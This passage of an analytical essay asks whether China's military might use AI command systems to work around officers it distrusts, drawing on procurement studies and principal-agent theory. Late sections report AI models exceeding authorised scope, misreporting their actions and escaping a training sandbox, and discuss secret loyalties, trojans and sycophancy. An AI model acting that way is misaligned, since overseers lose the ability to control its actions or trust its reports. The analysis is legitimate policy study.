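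Some of the requests about command concern events away from the battlefield. The PLA wants software that uses news, social media posts and business data to predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. At least one request was for a tool to help operational-level commanders plan a response to major events at home or abroad. Other requests are closer to combat. One was for a system that automatically matches intelligence from several sources by target location, and another was for a network that would let forces in different domains share reconnaissance and supporting fire. The PLA also asked for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

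Most of the targeting requests cover finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few cover assessing the damage after a strike. In the hunt for the missile launcher, such software would find the vehicle again after it drove off and later report whether the strike had hit it, but the people who now decide whether to fire would still make that decision.

Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret many of them as trials or prototypes, and suggest that the PLA may have low expectations for each project. The requests are evidence of wide curiosity, but an army can experiment with many tools before it decides to reorganize its command around any of them.

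The study has other limits, most of which the researchers state. It covers no classified documents, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. They did not count requests by task or technique, because many descriptions were too vague or covered several at once, so the study can't show what share of the PLA's interest goes to command software. It also can't show whether a request led to a working system that any unit adopted. Outsiders would have trouble checking the quotations, since the notices are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

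The lack of classified material matters most for the substitution view. If Beijing wanted a system for bypassing its generals, it would be unlikely to advertise for one to commercial software firms. The best evidence for the view could therefore be missing from the public requests.

### Where the claim about distrust comes from

The same three researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, made the political claim a month later in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), published in the American magazine Foreign Affairs. They write that the leadership in Beijing does not trust the PLA's chain of command and fears that it could not keep up with a fast-moving war. They think the PLA may be tempted to use decision-support systems as alternatives to a weak and inexperienced officer corps. They point out that the American military requires appropriate human judgement from well-trained personnel, and they fear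 that a PLA which relied too heavily on computer-generated analysis could misread military and diplomatic signals.

The article draws on thousands of procurement documents, but its statement about distrust is an interpretation of them. None of the requests for proposals quoted in the CSET study mentions distrust of officers. Such requests describe what the buyer wants and when, but seldom why, and the PLA has no reason to tell a software company that it thinks poorly of its brigade commanders. The study's only citation for distrust as a motive is an endnote to an earlier Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick, *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), about China's investment in military AI and the difficulties it faces. The claim is therefore older than the study.

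The sources also differ in how confidently they state this view. The study's summary says outright that the PLA views decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Its list of findings says more cautiously that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in such systems because it lacks trust in its officers' decision-making skills. The Foreign Affairs article states the distrust among China's leaders as fact, but describes the use of AI as an alternative only as a possibility.

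Independent evidence supports part of this view. The PLA's own press complained for years of the "five incapables" among its commanders, so the army has an obvious use for advisory software. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes PLA writings that treat AI as a shortcut around missing combat experience and immature doctrine, and warns that this may hide deeper problems in training and campaign design.

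The purchases can't confirm the motive, however, because an army that trusted its officers completely might make most of them too. A fleet of drones, for example, sends back more video than people can watch, however much their commanders trust them. The Foreign Affairs article compares several of the requests to American programmes, including one that links the sensors, headquarters and weapons of different services. The Pentagon started that programme for reasons other than distrust of its officers.

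The article does identify an apparent difference from American projects. Besides tools for planning and targeting, the PLA is developing systems that follow international news, identify the political views of foreign populations and predict unrest. They would mainly serve senior leaders, who want to know what is happening in the world and what to do about it. A brigade commander has little use for a forecast of protests in another country, so these systems would do little to make up for weak officers in the field.

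### Doubts about skill and doubts about obedience

Roff and Forethought describe a ruler whose soldiers may refuse orders, while Probasco and colleagues are concerned with officers who obey but make bad decisions. Their study refers explicitly to decision-making skills. The phrase about the chain of command in Foreign Affairs could include loyalty, but the next sentence is about using AI to overcome limited battlefield experience. The general argument therefore supports the Chinese claim less than it first appears to. It explains why a ruler might want machines that can't refuse him, but the procurement evidence mostly shows an army that wants better-informed officers.

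Decision-support software does very little to stop an officer from refusing an order. A brigade commander who won't fire at the launcher because he thinks the war is a mistake can ignore every option the software offers him. But the software can expose his refusal. If it records that he had the target and a workable option, he can't tell the Party committee afterwards that he lost the launcher among the trees.

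Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, raises a version of the claim based on loyalty. She suggests that if corruption continues among the PLA's senior officers, its leaders could seek AI-enabled command as a way to overcome potential disloyalty. She presents this as a possibility and does not report that it has happened. Corruption also does not necessarily imply disloyalty. A general who takes bribes on missile contracts might still carry out every order in a war, although a leader who discovers the bribes will wonder what else the general has concealed. Nouwens treats AI-enabled command as a distant prospect, and the obstacles she lists include political risk, unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data. Where the CSET requests concern loyalty, they are for software that monitors people, possibly including soldiers, without replacing them.

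Lim thinks the purges and the turn to AI both stem from Xi's problem of keeping control of an army whose competence he doubts. Yet Lim finds almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI. He concludes that if this is happening, the leadership is imposing it on an institution whose stated position is the opposite.

It isn't clear how much this counts against the substitution view. Officers read PLA Daily, and a leadership that planned to work around them would gain nothing by announcing it there. The newspaper's position is stronger evidence that such a plan would meet resistance than that no plan exists.

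### Directing units from the top

In a centralising variant of the substitution view, AI lets senior leaders direct units that they once had to entrust to lower-level commanders. This variant avoids much of the difficulty because it does not require a machine to do an officer's job.

Armies have middle-ranking commanders partly because nobody at the top can attend to everything. Suppose a headquarters can direct eight units at a time. To control 64 battalions, it needs eight brigade commanders, each with eight battalions. Each brigade commander knows things that headquarters doesn't, has troops who are used to his orders, and can delay or quietly alter an instruction. If software let headquarters follow and direct all 64 battalions itself, headquarters could rely on its own judgement instead of the brigade commanders' and would have much less need to trust them.

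In the launcher example, the theatre command would receive the drone's video directly. Its software would match the video with other intelligence and identify the nearest battery within range. An officer at the theatre would approve the strike, and the order would go straight to the battery, with a copy to the brigade commander, who would have no chance to refuse it. The battery's crew could still refuse, but they are a handful of people with no view of the wider battle. If the theatre used a munition that was already circling overhead, it would not need the crew either.

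This arrangement would help with both kinds of distrust, because an incompetent brigade commander would have fewer decisions to get wrong and a disloyal one would have fewer to obstruct. The same software can also have opposite political effects depending on who has it. A subordinate who has it in the brigade is better informed and so more able to act without his superiors, but if the theatre command has it, his superiors can more easily do without him.

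The procurement evidence fits this variant better than it fits the replacement of weak officers, though still loosely. Probasco and colleagues observe that decision-support systems can centralise command and coordinate many weapons at once, especially autonomous ones, but they do not attribute this point to any PLA document. The closest to a concrete example is the request to control more than 80 airborne assets. Eighty crewed aircraft would need at least eighty pilots, any of whom could turn back. If the aircraft are drones under common control, a few operators in one building might manage them all, much as the reader commenting on Roff's post imagined for riot police. But the study does not say who would hold the controls. Control by a theatre command would centralise power, whereas control by a brigade would put the 80 aircraft under a colonel. The study also does not say what the aircraft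 would carry or whether a human would approve each strike.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, including the PLA's skip-echelon command and Wortzel's forecast of centrally directed soldiers. Lim offers two explanations for why Xi has left so many seats on the CMC empty. Xi may accept lower readiness in exchange for political reliability, or he may consider the commission increasingly ceremonial because he and his personal staff now exercise operational authority. If the second explanation is right, he has reduced the top layer of command without first replacing it with software.

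CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* cautions that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit how much it gains from decision-support systems. A recommendation produced in seconds loses much of its value if it must then wait in a queue for approval from an officer several levels higher. The theatre command could let its software approve routine cases, but that would delegate decisions to a machine, which the centralising variant does not in itself require.

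The arrangement also depends on communications that an enemy will try to cut. The PLA is aware of this, and the CSET collection includes requests for algorithms to counter jamming and for networks that connect aircraft, surface platforms and individual soldiers. Some links will still fail. A unit that has lost contact with the theatre command can stop and wait, which may lose the battle. Its commander can take over, but then the Party needs the trustworthy and capable officer it had hoped to do without, and he will have had little practice making his own decisions. Or the machines can continue under their last instructions, with nobody able to intervene. A leadership that centralised command because it distrusted its officers might find this last option the most acceptable, even though it would leave lethal decisions to machines.

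## The view that obedient machines would not solve the control problem

There are two reasons to doubt the substitution view's assumption that a machine that follows orders would give the Party more control than a colonel who might not. Instead of controlling the colonel, the Party would have to control the people who build the machine, supply its data and switch it on. A machine that never disobeys can also serve its ruler badly.

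### Why an officer shirks

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) applies the principal-agent problem to soldiers and the civilians they serve. An officer "works" when he does what his leaders want in the way they want it, and "shirks" when he does something else. *Agency Theory*, an article that tests Feaver's ideas on African armies, points out that an officer who pursues a goal with great energy is still shirking if it is not the goal his leaders had in mind.

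In its simplest form, the model has an officer shirk when

G > p × P

where G is what he gains by it, p is the chance that his leaders find out, and P is the cost to him of the punishment. To take invented numbers, suppose a brigade commander gains 10 by reporting his unit as readier than it is. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent and the punishment would cost him 40, he expects to lose 8, so he lies. If extra inspections raise the chance to 30 per cent, he expects to lose 12 and tells the truth.

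Feaver adds that leaders may not dare to punish an army, because it has weapons, whereas economists usually assume that punishment follows detection. If leaders punish only half of the offences they find, the commander's expected loss falls from 12 to 6, and he lies again.

China under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, shows both weaknesses. Hu had no military background and relied on two vice chairmen of the CMC, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, who together ran military command, political work and promotions. According to Kou (2017), in *Xi Jinping in Command*, they took bribes for promotions and reduced Hu to a figurehead. Detection was unlikely because the men best placed to report the offence were committing it. Hu also had few means of punishing them. Kou interprets Xi's concentration of power in the chairman as an attempt to correct this.

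Feaver built the model for the United States and doubted that it would fit countries where soldiers do not accept a civilian's right to punish them. *Agency Theory* argues that it can, because leaders can still monitor and punish a reluctant army to some degree. Jaehwan Lim, who applied the model to China in 2024, cautions that soldiers differ from employees. An employee might do no work if he could get away with it, but soldiers usually share their leaders' wish to defend the country and disagree over how to do it and how much to sacrifice for it. An officer may therefore shirk because he believes he is right.

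### Who takes the officer's place

A munition has no career to protect and no opinion about the war. Its G is zero, so the ruler does not need to threaten it, which makes the substitution view attractive.

The people around the munition still have something to gain, however, and each has his own G, p and P. In the hunt for the missile launcher, an engineer who helped write the description of the target may hide a fault to meet a deadline. The contractor who supplied pictures to train the software to recognise the target may charge for pictures he never checked. A technician who loads the updates can sell access. Whoever holds the codes that arm the weapon can refuse to use them, or use them for someone else.

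*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the history of military automation, gives a general reason to expect this. Computers seldom just replace people, because they also create work in design, repair and infrastructure. The article quotes David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to navy ships to change software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He thought military software became reliable only through such repairs, but anyone who can repair a weapon's software in the field can also tamper with it.

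The exchange does have advantages for the Party. Engineers are mostly unarmed, so it can arrest one without fearing a mutiny, which nearly closes the gap between detection and punishment that worried Feaver. But detection becomes harder. Hundreds of people see a battalion refuse to move, while a changed line of code may have no witnesses, and a commissar who found it probably couldn't tell what it did. The Party would need other engineers to check the code, and those engineers are agents too. It already has this problem with commissars. ORCA's *Xi Jinping's Control over the PLA* describes them as monitors in theory who in practice depend on the PLA for rank, grade and pay, and report to the military chain of command rather than to civilian Party authorities.

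In the worst case, somebody gives the machine what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the institution that owns it but works for someone else. Forethought considers the head of an AI company most likely to do this, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also manage it. Once AI systems do most of a company's engineering, a disloyal generation could build the same loyalty into the next, and disloyal systems could eventually reach the armed forces. They might pass every security test and act only after the army had deployed them.

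Forethought judged in April 2025 that nobody could easily give a leading model a secret loyalty unnoticed, because doing so would take a great deal of technical work and the kinds of deception engineers could train into a model at the time were easy to discover. Detection may also improve, since auditors can test a model on any input they like, study its internal activity and search its training data. But Forethought distinguishes a secret loyalty, which makes a model pursue its master's interests flexibly, from a "trojan", a hidden change that controls a model's behaviour on a few rare inputs. A plotter inside the PLA might need only a trojan, because for many coups it would be enough if a command system stopped working on one particular morning.

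### An illustration with one hundred commanders

Replacing many officers with copies of one system also changes how losses are distributed. Suppose the Party has 100 commanders and each has a 1 per cent chance of defecting in a crisis, whatever the others do. On average, one defects. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, and the chance that five or more do is about one in 300. The chance that all 100 defect is one in 10^200.

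Now suppose that copies of one model command all 100 units, with a 1 per cent chance that someone has subverted the model. The average loss is still one unit, but the Party would lose all 100 units in one crisis out of 100 and none in the rest.

| | 100 independent commanders | 100 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of units lost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing five or more | 0.3% | 1% |
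| Chance of losing all 100 | practically nil | 1% |

A ruler's choice between the two should depend on what he fears. If a single rogue unit would be a catastrophe, as it might be with nuclear missiles, the shared model is much safer, because the chance of losing at least one unit falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. A ruler who mainly fears a coup is safer with the commanders, because he can survive a few defections as long as enough of the army stays loyal to put them down.

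The example assumes that officers decide independently, which makes human armies look safer than they are. Officers who had bought their posts from the same vice chairman might well have followed him as a group. If the 100 commanders belonged to five networks of 20, each with a 1 per cent chance of defecting together, the average loss would still be one unit, but the chance of losing at least 20 would be nearly 5 per cent. Even so, the chance of losing all five networks would be only one in ten billion. Human plotters also have to recruit one another, and anyone they approach may inform on them, whereas someone who has subverted a shared model does not need to recruit anyone else.

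### Orders that leave things out

Even without a traitor, rules written in advance have gaps, and some of these concern politics. Feaver argues that leaders want more from soldiers than completed tasks. They want to make the important decisions themselves and to choose which ones to leave to the army. They also want soldiers to avoid weakening civilian authority in the long run, even while carrying out an order. An order to destroy a missile launcher covers none of this. A colonel who sees the launcher heading for a neutral country's border would probably stop to ask whether Beijing still wants the strike, whereas the munition will stop only if somebody thought of the border beforehand.

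Programmers normally fill such gaps once a system is in use. Parnas warned that they would have no time to do so in a missile war, which he expected to last 30 to 90 minutes.

The most awkward omission for the Party may be whose orders the machines should obey. In 2004 Jiang Zemin no longer led the Party but still chaired the CMC, and Kou describes a dispute among the top leaders of the Party and the army over whether he should hand the chairmanship to Hu. Guo and Xu backed Jiang. If the PLA had owned autonomous weapons then, one programmed to obey the head of the Party and another to obey the CMC chairman could have ended up on opposite sides.

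Xi now holds both posts, so the two instructions currently have the same effect, though a succession could separate them again. ORCA expects officers to withhold their pledges of loyalty if rivals challenge Xi, then side with whoever wins. A ruler has good reason to want machines that cannot withhold their loyalty in this way. But the rest of the Party might want the army to be able to change sides after a leader has lost, and machines tied to one man's codes could keep fighting for him.

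### False reports as inputs

Lim objects instead that the machines may receive false information. Decision-support AI depends on data, and much of an army's data comes from officers' reports on their own units. If the purges have taught officers to send only good news upwards, the software will learn from those reports and base its advice on them. The leadership turned to AI because it distrusted its officers, but the AI still relies on what those officers report. Their false reports may also seem more trustworthy when they reappear in the software's output, in what Lim calls "the guise of automated certainty".

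In Feaver's terms, the machine prevents the commander from shirking when he carries out a decision, but he can still lie beforehand. The commander with the hypothetical gain of 10 has the same reason to inflate his readiness report whether a general or a program reads it.

Lim searched PLA Daily for signs that the army sees the danger, using the same collection of articles and keyword method as in his counts on command authority. About 340 articles connect AI with training data, data quality, sampling or data governance. The annual count rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Some articles are technically sophisticated, warning, for example, that skewed training data could lead a model to waste fire on secondary targets, or that a model trained on narrow data may score well in tests and perform badly elsewhere.

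Articles on AI's data increased more than eightfold between 2018 and 2025, about three times the growth in the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole, so its greater interest in AI does not fully explain the increase.

Terms for false or concealed reporting also appear in 50 to 70 of the newspaper's articles a year. The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared 6 times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The phrase is rare enough that a single campaign could explain the rise. The CMC issued disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025 that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", and the newspaper may simply have been publicising them.

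Lim found no article that considers whether frightened officers might be corrupting the data that military AI will use. Well over a hundred articles discuss AI alongside the integrity of data, but those that mention both AI and false reporting concern civilian statistics, enemy tampering or technical flaws. Lim allows that this may be because nobody could publish such an argument in the CMC's own newspaper, since it would blame the chairman's purges. PLA engineers may understand the danger and discuss it in private. Lim replies that if an army can't name a problem in print, it can't debate it there or write doctrine for it.

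He also limits the argument to systems that use human reports, such as software that draws on readiness assessments, supply figures and personnel records. Systems that rely mostly on sensors, for targeting or for tracking submarines, are much less exposed to false reports. The drone that finds the launcher records a vehicle at the edge of a wood, whatever the brigade has told its superiors. But if other software chooses which battery should fire, and the nearest battery has reported twelve working launch vehicles when it has seven, the false report still affects the strike.

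The Party could reduce the problem by having machines count the vehicles too. Sensors can record fuel, ammunition and engine hours without relying on anyone's report. They are less useful for learning what a leader most wants to know about an untested army, such as whether its staffs can cope when a plan fails, because that information comes from exercises that officers design and grade.

### Machines that agree with their users

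Accurate data would not help if the software then adjusted its answer to suit the person asking, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. It can arise when developers train a language model on human ratings of its answers, because people tend to rate agreement highly.

PLA Daily called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" in a June 2026 article, which Liu describes in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The newspaper considered it far more dangerous in military use than in daily life. A sycophantic model may endorse an obvious error over the facts. It can also distort its assessment and leave out alternatives to support a choice that a commander has already made. The newspaper expected tactical and strategic mistakes to become more likely as generative AI spreads through command, intelligence assessment and war-gaming.

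Feaver's inequality does not cover this failure. The model gains nothing by flattering anyone and has no aim of its own to hide, yet it leaves its user as badly informed as flattering advisers would. If Xi asked such a system whether the PLA could win a particular war, the wording of his question might determine the answer.

The same fault lower in the chain of command would weaken central control. Software in a brigade would adapt to the commander, even one Beijing distrusted, and give him persuasive reasons for what he already wanted to do, perhaps including reasons not to carry out an order.

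Liu reports that the article gives technical causes, namely how developers train models and the feedback that users provide. This fits Lim's finding that the newspaper discusses AI's faults as engineering problems. In the PLA, however, the users giving feedback would be officers who have learned which answers are safe. If they mark down a model for saying that an exercise went badly, they will teach it to be as cautious as they are.

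### Whether present systems obey

The argument so far assumes that the machine will at least try to do as it is told. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the most capable systems do not always do so. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks that testers had authorised without checking back for instructions, and it sometimes misreported what it had done.

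Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* suggests that the new model was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. An army would face the same choice, because it wants a system that keeps looking for a launcher after losing track of it without breaking into a neighbouring command's network to find it.

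Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model attacked targets outside its permitted scope in nearly 30 per cent of runs, against about 6 per cent for one of its predecessors. In some runs it concluded that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it reasoned that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

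These results complicate the claim that a machine's G is zero. A model has no use for a bribe, but if its training rewards it for finishing tasks, it may act as though finishing were worth breaking a rule. This is shirking under Feaver's definition, because the system puts effort into something its principal did not want. The model's inaccurate accounts also make detection less likely, as a dishonest officer's would.

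Human supervision may not catch such behaviour in time. Mint describes an incident on 20 September in which another OpenAI model, supposedly cut off from the internet during training, found a gap and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, which is longer than the one hour that the munition hunting the launcher can stay in the air.

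None of this is evidence about Chinese weapons. The tests involved general-purpose models that can use software tools and make long plans. A munition that only matches shapes against a description cannot exceed its task so inventively. OpenAI also found the faults before release, so testing can catch such problems. The results are most relevant to a system that directs units, which would need the initiative and persistence that made these models hard to confine.

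### How reliable a machine has to be

Supporters of the substitution view can reply that the Party is comparing machines with officers who have sold promotions and faked exercises, not with perfect servants. A machine with known faults may still be the better choice, and engineers can rerun a test on it a thousand times, which nobody can do with a colonel's loyalty. This is a good answer to the objection that machines sometimes fail, but it is weaker against the illustration of the 100 units, where the machine and the officers were equally reliable on average. Even if the shared model were ten times as reliable as a commander, there would still be one chance in a thousand of losing all 100 units.

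The Party could lower that risk by using several models. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from multiple independent suppliers, though it has democracies in mind. If ten models each commanded ten of the 100 units, and each had a 1 per cent chance of subversion, the average loss would again be one unit, but the chance of losing all 100 would fall to one in 10^20. This calculation holds only if the models are independent. Developers often build new models on old ones, and OpenAI plans to use the base of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Ten Chinese suppliers who started from the same base model, or trained on the same falsified exercise records, could share a flaw.

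Dividing the codes among several people would reduce the risk from any one of them. Suppose that each holder has a 1 per cent chance of misusing his code and, separately, a 1 per cent chance of withholding it when the Party needs it. If a weapon requires codes from all three of its holders, the chance that they misuse it together is one in a million, but there is a 3 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks a legitimate order. If any two codes are enough, both risks fall to about 3 in 10,000, far below the 1 per cent risks of relying on one person. This arrangement resembles a very small Party committee and would fit Xi's statement, quoted by Kou, that the powers to decide, enforce and supervise should check one another. But Xi was describing the offices beneath him. Codes shared among his subordinates would protect him from any one of them, whereas a code that could stop the chairman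 would contradict the Chairman Responsibility System. Codes also do not protect against a technician who can change the software that checks them.

The Party could also keep its weapons simple. A munition that recognises one kind of vehicle, in one area, for one hour, does not use readiness reports or produce flattering assessments, and engineers can test it fairly thoroughly. This meets most of the objections, but the colonel would still do most of the same work. Someone in the brigade would have to decide when to launch the munition and over which valley, and a more reliable weapon does little to help if the Party distrusts that person.

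## The view that military need will decide, not Party control

The arguments so far all rest on the assumption that the Party's distrust of its officers matters for military AI, though they differ on how. That distrust may explain very little. Any armed force has reasons to let machines decide if it expects jammed radios, fast missiles and large numbers of drones, and reasons not to if it has seen software fail. If these reasons are strong enough, the PLA will delegate roughly the same decisions as other advanced militaries, regardless of what its commissars think.

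### Pressures on every armed force

Suppose the brigade hunting the missile launcher has a munition circling over the valley when the enemy jams the link to it. The munition can return, circle until its fuel runs out, or attack on its own, and only an attack will destroy the launcher. An American brigade would have the same options. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical to the American military because it is preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

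The PLA is a large part of the reason for that expectation. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025), a paper on Chinese command systems, reports that leading PLA theorists expect an enemy's command and communications networks to be the main targets in a war. American tactics include attacks on command centres, and according to Air Force Times, RAND's study of mission command suggests that a more decentralised PLA would withstand them better. Each side's jamming therefore gives the other a reason to want weapons that can finish a task on their own.

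Missile defence leaves even less time for human approval. If a missile appears 30 kilometres from a ship and flies at one kilometre a second, the crew has half a minute to detect it, identify it and fire. That is too short for a Party committee to meet, but it is also too short for an American captain to consult an admiral.

The more drones in a formation, the more targeting decisions someone has to make. If 300 drones each find one possible target every ten minutes, somebody has to make a decision every two seconds on average. A Chinese analyst quoted in Iida Masafumi's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022) expects swarms to grow from dozens of machines to hundreds and sometimes thousands.

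The reasons for caution are just as general. The Pentagon's original policy on autonomous weapons, as quoted by FAS, an American scientists' organisation, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the things that can make a weapon hit an unintended target. Jamming is therefore a reason both to give the munition more freedom and to worry about how it will act. Kania describes PLA writers' concern about a "cocoon room effect", in which a learning algorithm shows a commander more and more of the same kind of information until he loses sight of the rest of the battle.

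### What American policy requires

The United States military has no commissars, but it too insists on human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the current version of a directive first issued in 2012, requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that they undergo rigorous testing under realistic conditions.

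The rule is looser than it may sound. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and War on the Rocks points out that it prohibits no type of weapon that fits this definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgement for every case. The directive doesn't cover cyber operations or mines. A commander could comply with it by choosing a valley, a time and a description of the launcher to attack, then leaving the munition to find the target.

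American policy is also changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and states that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, an Argentine site's version of the same report. The 2023 wording may therefore not last. On 30 September the head of the Pentagon announced a new combatant command for autonomous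 warfare, as Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Congress may meanwhile write the older principle into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgement.

PLA Daily shows much the same mixture as the American documents, upholding the commander's authority while publishing theorists who expect machines to take it over. Leninism isn't needed to explain the American documents, so the Chinese statements on their own are poor evidence that the Party is holding the PLA back from delegating decisions to machines.

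The comparison can't show that Party control has no effect, though, because two armies can adopt the same rule for different reasons. It also compares a binding directive with a newspaper. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent to the directive and found less discussion of meaningful human control in Chinese writing than in American debates.

### How PLA theorists reason

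Iida, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, surveyed the debate among PLA theorists about autonomy and found that they mostly divide decisions by speed and by what is at stake. If Party control shaped their thinking, they might be expected to divide decisions by political importance instead.

The most detailed proposal he describes comes from Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, who published it in PLA Daily in 2019. At the tactical level, they would give machines command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, because humans react too slowly. At the campaign level, where staffs plan operations and allocate forces, they would give machines only some authority. At the strategic level, AI would remain an assistant however good it became. Humans would decide when to start and stop fighting, and would control any weapon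 capable of mass casualties.

An American planner could accept nearly all of this. The paper makes an exception at the tactical level, where it calls for direct human command if a case is politically sensitive, has special objectives or takes place in a complex environment. The Party could cite political sensitivity to keep almost anything under human command. But every government has targets it wouldn't leave to a machine for political reasons, such as a neutral country's ship.

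Other theorists take more extreme positions. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defence University foresees a time when neural networks make some decisions without human involvement. Wang Ronghui, at an academy for armoured forces, thinks that humans will stay in charge because machines can't match their creativity or flexibility. Neither argument depends on the Party's right to command. This fits Lim's finding that PLA Daily defends human command in operational terms far more often than in political ones. Iida found no consensus among the theorists, who hadn't settled on a term for decisions that humans and machines make together.

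Kania's work gives the best support for the view that military need will decide, though she holds only a qualified version of it. In her 2020 paper, she found no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined than other militaries to remove humans from decisions. She expected it to keep humans in or on the loop in the near term for technical reasons, but thought this might change if having a human in the loop became a handicap. Her 2025 paper describes the PLA's approach as pragmatic compared with American and NATO debates, because its theorists look for whatever works in battle and don't treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. In her dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, she tests civil-military relations as one of several explanations for changes in Chinese command. She finds that the changes are better explained by the ideas about future technology that military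 and scientific experts develop in response to guidance from the leadership.

Politics still matters in this account. The dissertation also concludes that Chinese leaders weigh political control against autonomy separately in each domain and at each level of war. The 2020 paper suggests that leaders who prize central control may not want to give it up to individual humans, "let alone machines". Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, expects the PLA to use new technology differently from the American military, partly because the PLA is a different kind of organisation. Her evidence of pragmatism comes largely from scholars and scientists, who can propose a division of labour but cannot authorise it.

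### What stands in the way of a command brain

PLA researchers call the most ambitious form of AI command a "command brain". Nouwens reports that they see better simulation as a step towards it, because simulated battles would train officers who have never fought and generate data for the future system. The main obstacles are political risk, bias, unreliability, and shortages of trustworthy data and skilled people.

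Only the first of these is plainly political. Any military would struggle with the rest, and one that had not fought a major war for decades would be especially short of data. This supports the view that military need will decide, but political and technical problems overlap. If frightened officers falsify their reports, as Lim suspects, Party control causes some of the shortage of trustworthy data, even though an engineer would call it a technical problem.

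### An army for war or for the regime

This view also assumes that winning wars matters enough to the Party to outweigh its other concerns. Some analysts doubt this. Timothy Heath of RAND, for example, argues that the PLA remains focused on upholding Party rule rather than preparing for war. An army with that purpose could be slow in battle and still serve it, as long as it stayed loyal.

Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, argues against Heath and others. Tirk, who works at the US Air Force's institute for the study of Chinese aerospace power, accepts that the PLA would be called on if the regime were in danger of falling, but he thinks the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that has answered solely to the central Party leadership since 2018, has taken over suppressing unrest. This leaves the PLA free to prepare for war, and its spending suggests it is doing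 so. It has built copies of Taipei's government buildings for urban combat training, more than doubled its hardened aircraft shelters, and reorganised its reserves to support a long campaign, none of which would be much use for suppressing unrest.

Tirk also thinks that critics exaggerate how much political work hinders the military. They often cite a 60/40 split between military and political training, but he traces the figure to the initial training of enlisted recruits and warns against applying it to operational units. Political officers on submarines must meet the same military qualifications as their colleagues, and company commanders frequently swap roles with political instructors during exercises. If political officers come to understand combat as well as commanders do, fewer disagreements should delay decisions.

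Tirk's evidence is good on what the PLA prepares for, and it weakens the idea that the Party would accept a slow army for the sake of a loyal one. He offers much less evidence about delegation. He mentions AI mainly as a way to process data and speed up decisions, and doesn't discuss who would approve a machine's choices. A Party that badly wanted to take Taiwan might also want tighter control over the forces doing it, because a mistake could bring in the United States. Tirk expects the removal of senior generals in 2026 to make it harder for the CMC and the theatre commands to run complex operations. This suggests that the leadership will sometimes accept a less effective military for political reasons, though he allows that Xi may also have thought those generals were obstructing modernisation.

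### The amount of delegation and its form

Pressures that all militaries share can explain why they all delegate some decisions, but are less useful for explaining why one army lets a captain switch on a weapon that only a general may switch on in another.

If a Chinese and an American brigade both let the same circling munition attack without approval for each strike, they delegate the same number of decisions to the machine. But the American commander chooses the area of attack himself and can change it by radio. The Chinese commander has to launch within an area that his Party committee approved, ask the theatre command before changing the area, and explain the result to the committee. In this example, Party control changes the form of delegation (who sets the limits, who can change them and who answers for the outcome) but not the amount.

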